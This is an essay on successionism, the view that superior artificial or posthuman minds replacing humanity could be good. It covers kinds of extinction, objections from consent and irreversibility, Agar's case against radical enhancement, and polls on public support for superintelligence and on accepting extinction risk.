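In Tegmark's "descendants" scenario, artificial minds replace humans, and the last humans die proud of them, as parents might be of gifted children. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for superior minds to replace humanity. The debate is confusing because people use "human extinction" to describe a massacre, a world in which nobody has children, and a long series of changes that everybody wanted.

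### Kinds of extinction

Humans could disappear in four main ways. Artificial minds or some disaster could kill everyone. People could all decide to stop having children. Families could keep having children who differ slightly from their parents, until their descendants belonged to a new species. Or living people could transform themselves, for example by becoming emulations, until no biological humans were left.

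The philosopher Émile Torres defined two kinds of human extinction in an article for Salon (2023). Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. Final extinction occurs if the species disappears forever and leaves no successors.

Other writers use "humanity" more broadly. Torres (2025) gives two examples in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. On Bostrom's definition, an artificial mind could kill all 8 billion people without causing human extinction. Two people could therefore agree that humanity must not go extinct even if one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other is working to replace it.

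Humanity might also end while humans survive. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would still exist, but without science, art or complex language. She suspects many people would say that humanity had not survived, which suggests that they value human abilities and achievements more than the species. If humanity consists of those abilities and achievements, it could also continue without any humans.

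### Ten generations of enhancement

Suppose that every family freely chooses to enhance its children, and that average IQ rises by 10 points each generation. No procedure goes wrong, nobody suffers as a result, and everyone lives a full life. After ten generations, or roughly 250 to 300 years, the average is 100 points higher than today. The table compares this with three other cases.

| What has to end | Machines kill everyone and carry on | Everyone stops having children, with no successors | Ten generations of enhancement | A virus destroys human reason |
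|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* (terminal extinction) | Extinct | Extinct | Extinct only if the descendants are a new species | Survives |
| *Homo sapiens* and all successors (final extinction) | Survives, if the machines count as successors | Extinct | Survives | Survives |
| Earth-originating intelligent life | Survives | Extinct | Survives | Arguably extinct |
| *Homo sapiens* and descendants of comparable moral status | Depends on the machines' moral status | Extinct | Survives | Survives |
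| Human abilities and achievements | Depends on what the machines do | Extinct | Survives | Extinct |

In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, the philosopher Jon Rueda argues that enhancement could produce a new species. Biologists group organisms into species mainly by common descent, similar genomes and the ability to breed with one another. Heritable changes could accumulate over a very long time and might include genes from other animals. If posthumans and unenhanced humans could no longer have viable children together, they would be separate species.

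In the ten-generation case, no unenhanced humans would be left to test whether the enhanced could have children with them. Someone from the tenth generation might have been unable to have children with someone from the first, but everyone could have had children with people from the generation before. No child would belong to a different species from its parents, so terminal extinction could happen without happening on any particular date. Higher intelligence alone probably wouldn't cause it, for the same reasons that a separate enhanced species is unlikely, so the families would have to change much else as well.

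To assess whether extinction of this kind would be bad, Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process matters, so extinction that causes no suffering and cuts no lives short is not bad. Torres holds a view of this type, with some qualifications. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity is also bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, thought that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

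On the equivalence view, nothing is wrong with the ten-generation case. The same can be true on a further-loss view, because happiness, science and art all continue. People who object must value something more particular, such as the species itself or a connection with the past. *Weak transhumanism* takes the second concern seriously and compares posthumans' likely interest in us with our own interest in *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative that few people think about much. The tenth generation might know all about Shakespeare and still care about him only as people today care about stone tools. That would be a real loss, but very different from the deaths of 8 billion people.

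### The case for successionism

Successionists go further than tolerating a gradual change. Their argument has roughly this form.

1. What makes a life valuable is its capacities, such as consciousness, understanding and joy, and not its species.
2. Successors could have these capacities to a much greater degree than humans.
3. A future that contains more of what is valuable is better, whoever lives in it.
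4. Replacing humanity with such successors could therefore be an improvement.

Some versions add that humans ought to bring the replacement about. Rueda shows how one could reach this conclusion from an argument about parents. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that prospective parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one with the best prospects of a good life. If humanity as a whole has the same duty, it should choose the descendants with the best prospects. Those might be posthumans, in which case humanity would have to give way to them. Rueda calls this duty the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, but he rejects it.

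The argument becomes more dramatic if there could be many successors. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next 10 million years. If each posthuman had twice the welfare of a human, more than 250 trillion posthumans would have greater total welfare than Sagan's 500 trillion humans.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is a prominent successionist who organises events about a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held in New York in September 2025. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though attending doesn't prove they agreed with him. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggested that people should let AI carry the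 flame if it could take it much further and create forms of moral value that humans can't imagine. His argument depends on the successor being conscious and capable of more value than humans.

Others attach different conditions. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement called effective accelerationism, speaks of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Intelligence is a weaker requirement than consciousness, because a machine might be more intelligent than any human and feel nothing. A biologist at the symposium wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. But libraries also preserve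 human writing, and that doesn't mean nothing would be lost if their readers died.

In a 2017 article, *In defense of artificial replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argued that humans have a strong reason to create a much better world for their successors if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, and that this may mean letting artificial creatures with better lives replace them. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, cites Shiller's article and classes the wish to replace *Homo sapiens* as a form of pro-extinctionism, even when its supporters say they oppose human extinction. This label is accurate if "human" refers to the species, but it puts Shiller in the same category as people who want the world to be empty.

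### Partiality to one's own kind

It is hard to deny outright that capacities matter more than species. The pain of a conscious visitor from another planet would matter even though the visitor wasn't human. A better objection to the first premise accepts this but adds that humans can reasonably care especially about their own kind. Parents wouldn't exchange their daughter for a cleverer and happier child, and arguing that the other child would have a better life wouldn't show that they were mistaken. The Vox writer similarly argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves.

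Successionists reply that if it is wrong to favour white people over others, it is also wrong to favour humans over equally conscious machines. A person's species, like their skin colour, seems to have no bearing on how much they can enjoy or suffer. In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to the idea that digital minds should take over.

Preferring humans to their successors resembles racism much more in some situations than in others. Racism wrongs people who exist, by denying them respect, safety or a fair share. Humans who decline to create a successor don't treat any existing being badly. They are more like a couple who decide against having another child than an employer who turns away Black applicants. The philosopher R. M. Hare disagreed to some extent, since he thought that possible happy people have an interest in existing. But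 if that interest created a strong duty, ordinary couples would also wrong all the happy children they chose not to have.

The charge of prejudice becomes much stronger once conscious artificial minds exist. Parents may spend more on their own daughter than on a stranger's child, but they may not enslave the stranger's child to pay for her education. Partiality toward humanity could similarly justify humans in continuing to exist, having children and keeping a secure place to live, but it wouldn't justify torturing artificial minds or claiming every star for humanity.

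Anyone who defends partiality toward "our own kind" also has to explain who belongs to it. The tenth generation of enhanced humans would have different genes from ours, but they would descend from us through an unbroken chain of parents who loved their children. An AI that learned from human books would share much of our culture but have no such family tie to us. Someone who cares about family ties can therefore accept the tenth generation and reject the AI, while someone who cares mainly about culture has less reason to distinguish between them.

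### Uncertain successors

The second premise is that successors could have more of the capacities that matter. This may be true in principle, but humans would have to know that a particular successor had them, and a machine that had learned from human writing could describe joy without feeling any. Replacing humanity with unconscious machines would be a catastrophe by Faggella's own standard, because it would leave a universe full of activity that benefited nobody.

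The consciousness of biological posthumans would be much less doubtful, because they would descend from conscious beings and have similar brains. But Rueda raises a different uncertainty, which he calls the alignment problem. People today value intelligence and long life, so they imagine that posthumans with more of both would be better off, but posthumans might have quite different values. Chimpanzees couldn't have predicted that humans would care about music or mathematics, and people may be just as unable to predict what their successors would care about.

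Rueda adds that posthumans who followed the same principle might be dissatisfied with their welfare and seek their own extinction in favour of "post-posthumans". If every species should give way to a better one whenever it can make one, none may last long enough to enjoy the world it was created to enjoy. A successionist could answer that each stage would still be better than the one before. That position is consistent, but it means the worthy successor would be as replaceable as humans are.

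### The rights of people now alive

The third premise adds up value regardless of who gains and who loses. The clearest objection concerns the people already alive. Killing someone to use their resources for a happier person is murder, and it doesn't become acceptable when there are 8 billion victims or when the replacements are very happy. Most people who favor human extinction accept a similar limit. Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, rejects a "killing-extinction" and accepts only a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children.

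A dying-extinction avoids murder, but it could still cause harm. The last generation would grow old without young people to look after them, although machines might do the work. Many would also lose the sense that their projects had a future. Benatar himself thinks the last generation's lives might be so miserable that having some more children could be justified, so that the population shrinks in phases.

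Consent is another difficulty. One person may give up having children for the sake of a successor, but can't make that choice for anyone else. If 99% of people agreed, the remaining 80 million could go on having children, and their descendants might eventually restore the population. Complete replacement would then require force. Rueda calls a similar difficulty for posthuman evolution the replacement problem. Large parts of the population would probably decline to become posthuman, so humans and posthumans would live side by side, possibly with violent conflict between them.

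Rueda's objection from intergenerational justice concerns the generations living during the transition. They would pay for the research, live through the social disruption and forgo other uses of the money, such as reducing poverty. Laboratory animals would suffer in the experiments. The benefits would go to posthumans who might never exist, because war or an asteroid could end the project early. A strict utilitarian could still accept these sacrifices if the eventual benefit was large and likely enough. Shiller's condition that humans sacrifice little avoids part of the objection, but few real transitions would meet that condition.

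### Irreversibility and the option of sharing

Even if all three premises were true, they would make a stronger case for creating successors than for removing humans. The argument usually rests on a comparison between a world of successors and a world of humans alone, which leaves out a world that contains both. Rueda mentions this possibility. Like Shulman and Bostrom's compromise with super-beneficiaries, a shared world would require very little sacrifice, and it would also protect against a mistake about the successors.

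Suppose that a future with only successors would be worth 2 if they are conscious and 0 if they aren't, while a future with only humans would be worth 1. If there is a 90% chance that the successors are conscious, replacement has an expected value of

0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

Now suppose that humans keep 1% of all resources and successors get the other 99%. The expected value is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1.8 = 1.792.

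Sharing lowers the expected value by less than half a percent, but it means that humans survive in the one case in ten in which the successors turn out to feel nothing, and could perhaps start again. Letting humans keep 1% of resources can never lower the value by more than 1%, however much better the successors are.

A committed utilitarian could reply that if the future could hold 500 trillion successors, even 1% would amount to 5 trillion lives. That reply follows from the premises, but it assumes that people must surrender their whole future for a gain of at most 1%, and it doesn't allow for the possibility that replacement is a mistake. Humans who create successors and share the world with them can still change their minds about replacement a thousand years later. If humans have died out, only successors who know how to recreate them and want to can correct the mistake.

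Sharing may not be stable, since the stronger party could stop honouring the arrangement. This is a reason to be careful about creating successors at all, but it doesn't justify humans agreeing to go extinct.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Agar objects to successors partly because they might threaten ordinary humans. He also argues, in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), that people who became posthuman would themselves lose much of what they rightly value. He accepts moderate enhancement, which *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) defines as improving abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans. He rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels, for example to an intellect that dramatically exceeds Einstein's.

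His argument can be put in four steps.

1. Some experiences and ways of living are properly valuable to humans, even if members of another species would find no value in them.
2. Radical enhancement would change a person so much that they would value their experiences and achievements very differently.
3. They might then lose interest in the people, causes and memories that matter most to them now.
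4. People should judge this choice by their present values, so they should refuse it.

For Agar, an enhanced woman who says she is delighted with her new life and no longer misses her old friends hasn't shown that she chose well, because the procedure also changed the standard by which she judges that life.

He gives science and sport as further examples. People enjoy understanding where the universe came from, but the theories of radically enhanced scientists might be beyond everyone else. Spectators can appreciate a great sprinter partly because they know what it is like to run, and they might find it harder to care about someone who runs like a cheetah. But these losses would fall mainly on people who stayed unenhanced, so they are better reasons to worry about a divided society than to think enhancement would be bad for the enhanced.

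Transhumanists, who want to use technology to take people beyond present human limits, can answer Agar from his own premises. Bostrom argues that people already value intelligence, emotional control and long, healthy lives, so they already have a reason to want much more of each. Blackford, who is sympathetic to gradual enhancement, adds that human values vary widely and don't necessarily include staying human; the wish to escape human limits may itself be characteristic of humans.

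Blackford also points out that people often choose to have children, join the army or train as doctors, knowing that this will change their values. But he concedes that becoming posthuman is different in an important way, because nobody has done it yet, whereas someone who wants to become a doctor can watch and talk to doctors. He therefore recommends small steps, with a chance to stop after each one.

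*Weak transhumanism* develops this idea into a set of rules. Each new enhancement should be moderate compared with what the person could already do, and society should debate each round before it begins. Some changes would have to happen before birth or in early childhood, when a person has no settled values to lose. If the only available next step is radical, society should generally stop. The proposal measures each person's starting point at the age of two or later, so even an enormous change before birth wouldn't count as a change for that child. The main limit on the pace is the requirement that each generation add only a little to the one before.

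Agar's argument is therefore strong against an adult who wants to become vastly more intelligent in one step, and much weaker against the ten-generation case, in which nobody suddenly becomes indifferent to their own family. The values of the first generation may still disappear by the tenth, but values have changed greatly over the last ten generations too, and few people would want their ancestors of 1750 to have prevented that.

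### Whether a transformed person survives

If living people transformed themselves into posthumans, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without anyone appearing to die. This would be a peaceful transition if each person survived the change, and a mass death if they did not. Agar fears that radical enhancement would split a life in two, because the new person would find the old one's memories too dull to keep. Blackford replies that transforming the species isn't the same as death, but this doesn't settle whether each individual would survive.

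Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times, such as remembering an experience or still holding an intention, and it comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember almost nothing from when she was 5, but at 60 she remembered much of her life at 50, and similar links form a chain from age 80 back to her childhood.

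Suppose a gradual transformation preserves 95% of a person's memories, values and habits each year, with losses spread evenly. After 50 years, about 8% of the original remains (0.95⁵⁰). A sudden procedure might leave the same 8% overnight. Connectedness between the beginning and the end is equally weak in both cases, but only the gradual version has a continuous chain. If continuity is enough for survival, the person who changed gradually is still alive. If people should care about connectedness instead, both have lost most of what mattered, as have many people who grow old.

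Emulation also raises the question of whether the person being scanned survives. Suppose a scanner copies a man's brain without damaging it and starts the copy on a computer. The copy remembers his childhood and believes it is him, but the original man is still alive. If he would regard the copy as somebody else, it is hard to see why destroying his brain during the scan would make the copy him. Parfit's answer was that identity matters less than people think, and that psychological links to a future person can preserve what is worth caring about. Someone who believes that survival requires the same living brain would think the destructive scan kills the man.

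If a whole population uploaded itself, it would therefore have survived according to one theory and killed itself according to the other. The copies' memories and sincere reports of survival would be the same in either case, so they could not show which theory was right. *Weak transhumanism* is similarly cautious about sudden radical enhancement. It would let people who had fallen far behind an enhanced society catch up this way only after a full assessment and with their informed consent, as some countries require for voluntary euthanasia.

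## Human survival as a condition of public support

Anyone who wants superior minds to replace humanity has to persuade the people who would be replaced. This suggests that no programme of intelligence enhancement, whether it enhances people or builds artificial minds, can win public support unless humanity would survive it. The claim has no standard statement, but different writers defend parts of it, which fit together as follows.

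1. A change that affects everyone needs broad public support.
2. Few people will support a change that they expect to end humanity.
3. People who disagree about everything that should happen later can still agree that humanity should survive.
4. A programme of intelligence enhancement therefore has to preserve humanity, and its supporters and opponents can demand this together.

### Who defends the premises

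The mathematician Olle Häggström defends the first premise in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump the gap in a drawbridge that has started to open, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first. Häggström complains that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whom advanced AI might kill.

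Häggström doubts that individual consent, such as a patient's right to refuse an operation, can work for projects that affect everyone. Hardly any large project could go ahead if each person had a veto, including the ones that have made the world richer, but without a veto some people have to live with a decision they opposed. He asks instead for democratic consent, which would require elections fought largely over AI risk and voters who understood the subject. In his 2026 post *Full speed ahead!*, he puts the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

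In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) apply a similar principle to research on human extinction. They think it is undemocratic for a small group's values to guide decisions about all of humanity, with transhumanism as one example. Of the 760 members who replied to the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties.

Häggström also comes close to stating the second premise. He expects the average person to reject a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030. This claim is stronger than the argument needs, since the premise only concerns changes that people expect to end humanity.

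The third premise comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who know that many readers will dislike their plan to enhance researchers. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they ask those readers to help shut down frontier AI development anyway, and say that everyone can argue later about whether governments should ban or subsidise human enhancement.

An appeal to human survival can win support from people who agree on very little else. A Catholic who opposes all genetic enhancement and a transhumanist who hopes to become an emulation can both want to be alive in 2040. But they may disagree if the danger is a slow replacement instead of a massacre, since many transhumanists count posthumans as part of humanity. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres warns that when transhumanists promise to prevent human extinction, most people will take it as a promise to preserve the species.

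People who want humanity to survive also disagree about how to achieve it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people with other plans generally agree on shutting down the AI companies first. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) disagrees with shutting them down first. He thinks giving up superintelligence is dangerous too, because it could help prevent wars and defend against new bioweapons.

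To protect the agreement that does exist, Cremer and Kemp suggest separating the study of how to prevent extinction from judgements about which futures are good. Bostrom's older definition of an existential catastrophe combines the two, because it includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would be a catastrophe. Many people who want to prevent extinction would not want to prevent such a future.

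### Three readings of the condition

A politician who says that humanity must survive might mean that people won't vote for a programme that ends it. A philosopher might mean that nobody has the right to run such a programme, and a cautious planner might mean that humanity has to be around to correct its mistakes.

| What survival is needed for | Why humanity has to survive | How the programme could still fail |
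|---|---|---|
| Winning support | Most people oppose extinction | Voters reject it over inequality, safety or jobs |
| Legitimacy | Ending humanity overrides everyone who refuses | Rulers impose it without consent |
| Keeping options open | An extinct humanity can't change course | A permanent ruler prevents the survivors from changing course |

Public support depends on what people expect to happen. A company could win support for a programme that then killed everyone by hiding the danger, and voters could reject a safe programme because they didn't believe its engineers. Human survival is therefore a condition of public support only where voters are well informed.

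Whether a programme is legitimate depends on who agreed to it. Eight billion people will never all agree to die out, so any programme that ended humanity would override those who refused. But human survival isn't enough to make a programme legitimate. A government would have no right to secretly edit a tenth of all embryos, for example, even if everybody lived.

The planner's reading of the survival condition doesn't depend on votes. If humanity survives with enough knowledge and power to change course, people can decide in 2100 to enhance themselves, build successors or do neither.

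### What people think of extinction

A survey can test only the first reading. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. They then adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's into questions for larger samples. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as the second best, and one that kills everybody as the worst.

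Those participants then had to say which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying or the one between 80% and everybody dying. Someone who thinks mainly of the victims will choose the first, because it involves more deaths, while someone who thinks mainly of humanity's lost future will choose the second. The researchers describe people who choose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

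The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one 855, and each person saw one of five versions.

| Version of the question | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| People can't have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
| Humans die, with a reminder that humanity could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
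| Humans die, but any survivors' descendants have a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

These results support the second premise but change its meaning. Most people oppose extinction, but without prompting they seem to object mainly to the deaths. They might oppose a programme that killed 80% of humanity nearly as much as one that killed everyone, even if the survivors recovered. To win their support, a programme would have to spare the people now alive, and the survival of humanity would follow from that.

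The version in which nobody dies comes closest to a peaceful replacement. In that version, more of the British participants cared whether anyone would be left. The increase among Americans was smaller and could be due to chance. The last row might give a successionist some hope, because if people object to extinction for forfeiting a wonderful future, they might object less if successors were going to enjoy that future. The experiment didn't test this, because the future it described belonged to humans.

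In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and a Chinese sample of 143 how they would judge human extinction within the next 100 years. In each sample, 66% to 70% called extinction bad, 6% to 9% called it good, and 21% to 27% called it neither.

These answers suggest a rough ceiling on support for a programme that voters knew would end humanity. If only those who called extinction good voted for it, it would get less than 10% of the vote. If everyone who called extinction neither good nor bad joined them, it would get between 30% and 34%, still well short of a majority. But the samples were small, and most participants imagined a catastrophe with great suffering. A painless end might attract more support, although on average participants considered that bad too.

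Opposition to human extinction is widespread, but it doesn't dominate people's politics. In the first American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. When the second sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in the first sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said it would have to be 30% to deserve the highest priority. Among Chinese respondents, the medians were 15% and 40%.

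Coleman and colleagues also tried to change these priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Some participants first considered how likely it would have to be that everyone in a city of a million would die before they made preventing it the highest priority. This lowered the median probability at which they would give preventing human extinction the same priority from 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no more priority over issues such as education than the other participants did. Voters who would reject certain extinction might therefore still elect a government that accepted a 5% risk of it, if they preferred its health policy.

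### Objections to brain chips

Human intelligence amplification can be unpopular even when humanity's survival isn't in question. In *AI and Human Enhancement*, Pew Research Center asked Americans about the widespread use of computer chips in the brain "to more quickly and accurately process information". Fifty-six percent said this would be a bad idea for society, 13% said it would be a good idea, and 31% weren't sure. Asked about themselves, 78% said they wouldn't want such a chip and 20% said they would. The survey covered 10,260 adults in the first week of November 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*.

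People's objections concerned inequality, safety, social pressure and nature. Some 57% expected the chips to widen the gap between higher and lower incomes, while 10% expected them to narrow it. 78% thought people would probably or definitely start using them before anyone fully understood the effects on health. Six in ten expected most people to feel pressure to get one, and 63% said the idea was meddling with nature and crossed a line. A programme could therefore keep everybody alive and still be very unpopular. Pew's published results on brain chips include no question about extinction, so they can't show whether anyone feared it.

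The chip's design made some difference, with 59% saying that widespread use would be more acceptable if people could turn its effects on and off. Vanian (2022) reported in Fortune that six in ten Americans would therefore consider an implant, but someone can find an idea more acceptable and still reject it. The purpose mattered more. Implants were favoured by 77% for helping paralysed people move and by 64% for treating mental decline in old age. Supporters of enhancement might therefore gain more support by starting with treatments than by promising that humanity will survive.

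### Polls on superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg reported the statement the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

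The signatories included Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. They didn't have to agree on what they feared most. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces the preamble, which mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control before "potential human extinction". The statement doesn't specify how much support counts as strong or which countries' people have to give it.

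*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that in the institute's poll of Americans, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, because the respondents who didn't choose the status quo may include people who wanted something else or had no opinion.

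Other polls also found majorities against superintelligence. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans, described in Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent it. Three years later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building it. The questions differ too much to show a trend.

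Fear of extinction is only part of the explanation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. The following month, a poll for ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked about the level of risk. The figures below come from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

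| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

In the same poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. At least 24% of Americans therefore called AI bad without seeing such a risk, and a credible guarantee of survival would not address their objections.

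The public also wants limits on AI that stop short of a complete halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Respondents hoped for medical breakthroughs and thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

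Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so these polls can't show whether Häggström's global majority exists. They also measure attitudes to danger, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to an offer of peaceful replacement by conscious successors.

### Development without public support

AI companies are building more capable systems anyway. According to the Vox article, a handful of chief executives decided for everyone else that machines smarter than humans should exist. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

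Häggström gives an older example, the first nuclear test in 1945. Beforehand, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They reported that this was very unlikely but that further work on the subject was "highly desirable". The test went ahead in secret, so the public had no say. Those in charge didn't know at the time, as scientists do now, that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited.

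Such cases show that a programme can go ahead without public support, but how much support it needs depends on the technology. A clinic can select embryos only for couples who choose to use it. An AI company needs investors, chips, electricity and land. It can do without most people's approval, though local opposition can still hinder it. In the ABC News poll, about two thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres.

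Even enhancement that depends on volunteers can go ahead without majority support. The 20% of American adults who said they would want a brain chip amount to roughly 50 million people. If the chips worked, that would be more than enough to create an enhanced minority while most of the country disapproved.

A government's power to ignore its citizens does not make its programme legitimate. If the public can't stop a dangerous programme in advance, people's survival matters more, because they may only be able to correct the result afterwards.

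### Accepting a risk of extinction

No programme can guarantee survival, so supporters will have to say how much risk they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this level of risk a person's "Faust parameter", and Häggström reports that Aaronson's own is 2%. Aaronson reasons that other dangers already threaten humanity and that AI might save people from them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish actors should be willing to gamble more.

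Häggström won't name his own limit, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying a limit to each new AI model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving n releases would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 35th release.

Bostrom arrives at far higher limits. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch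 increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. At a risk of 95%, people could expect 0.05 × 1,400, or 70 years, instead of 40. But there would be 19 chances in 20 that everyone died immediately. The limit depends heavily on how much life people stand to gain. If a successful launch gave them only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would fall to 33%.

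Bostrom also considers waiting until AI is safer, and this case shows more clearly what the sum leaves out. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and ten years of safety research would cut it to 5%. Suppose also that, as in his model, one in forty people dies of ordinary causes each year.

| | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the launch kills everyone | 20% | 5% |
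| Share of people now alive who die before the launch | 0% | 22% |
| Life expectancy of people now alive | 1,120 years | 1,045 years |

Launching now gives people a longer life expectancy than waiting, although it is four times as likely to end humanity. The calculation treats the deaths of 22% of today's people during the wait as equivalent to a similar chance that everybody dies. But if those people die over ten years, they leave behind children, friends and a society that carries on. The calculation also leaves out everyone born during the wait or later.

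Bostrom acknowledges that this analysis considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations to later work. Häggström finds this inadequate because a reckless policy could take effect before the later work appears. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent and mostly reduces people's interests to their own well-being. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader similarly argued that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Someone replied that many people also want their parents to live, which is a reason to hurry. A commenter also argued that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view than Bostrom's, since they care little about people in other countries.

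Bostrom's formula suggests that these other concerns matter a great deal. Someone who cared only about their own years of life would refuse even a 1% risk only if they valued 1,400 years at no more than 40.4 ordinary ones. Few people are that indifferent to a much longer life. Those who refuse probably care about something the formula omits, or don't believe the promise of a longer life.

Häggström and one of his readers disagree about whether most people would refuse. The reader would "absolutely accept" a 1% risk of extinction in return for lives of 1,000 years, and would seriously consider 20%. Häggström replied that the ordinary people he knows think very differently, and that someone should at least ask them before setting the world on fire. He added that it takes a great deal of wishful thinking to believe the risk is as low as 1%, or even 20%.

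The reader answered that Häggström shouldn't take the result of a referendum for granted, and that most decisions in history were made without one. He also feared that without superintelligence, humanity would die out within a thousand years or end up in a dictatorship. When the reader asked for a calculation behind the double-digit risk, Häggström declined, saying that too little is known about a world with superintelligence, so the numbers would only be decoration. By the end, the reader agreed that proper work on alignment should come first.

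The polls don't settle this dispute. The CBS results suggest that Americans will tolerate some danger in return for medical progress, which supports the reader's position. But nobody in that survey had to weigh a life of 1,000 years against a stated risk of extinction. In a good study, researchers would ask people in many countries whether they would accept that risk at several levels, and whether they would impose it on those who refused.

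Bostrom's comparison with surgery is weakest on that last question. A heart patient risks only their own life, and other patients can decline the operation, but nobody can decline a risk of extinction. If 60% of the world voted to accept a 1% chance of extinction, the other 40%, or 3.2 billion people, would face the same risk, as would children too young to vote.
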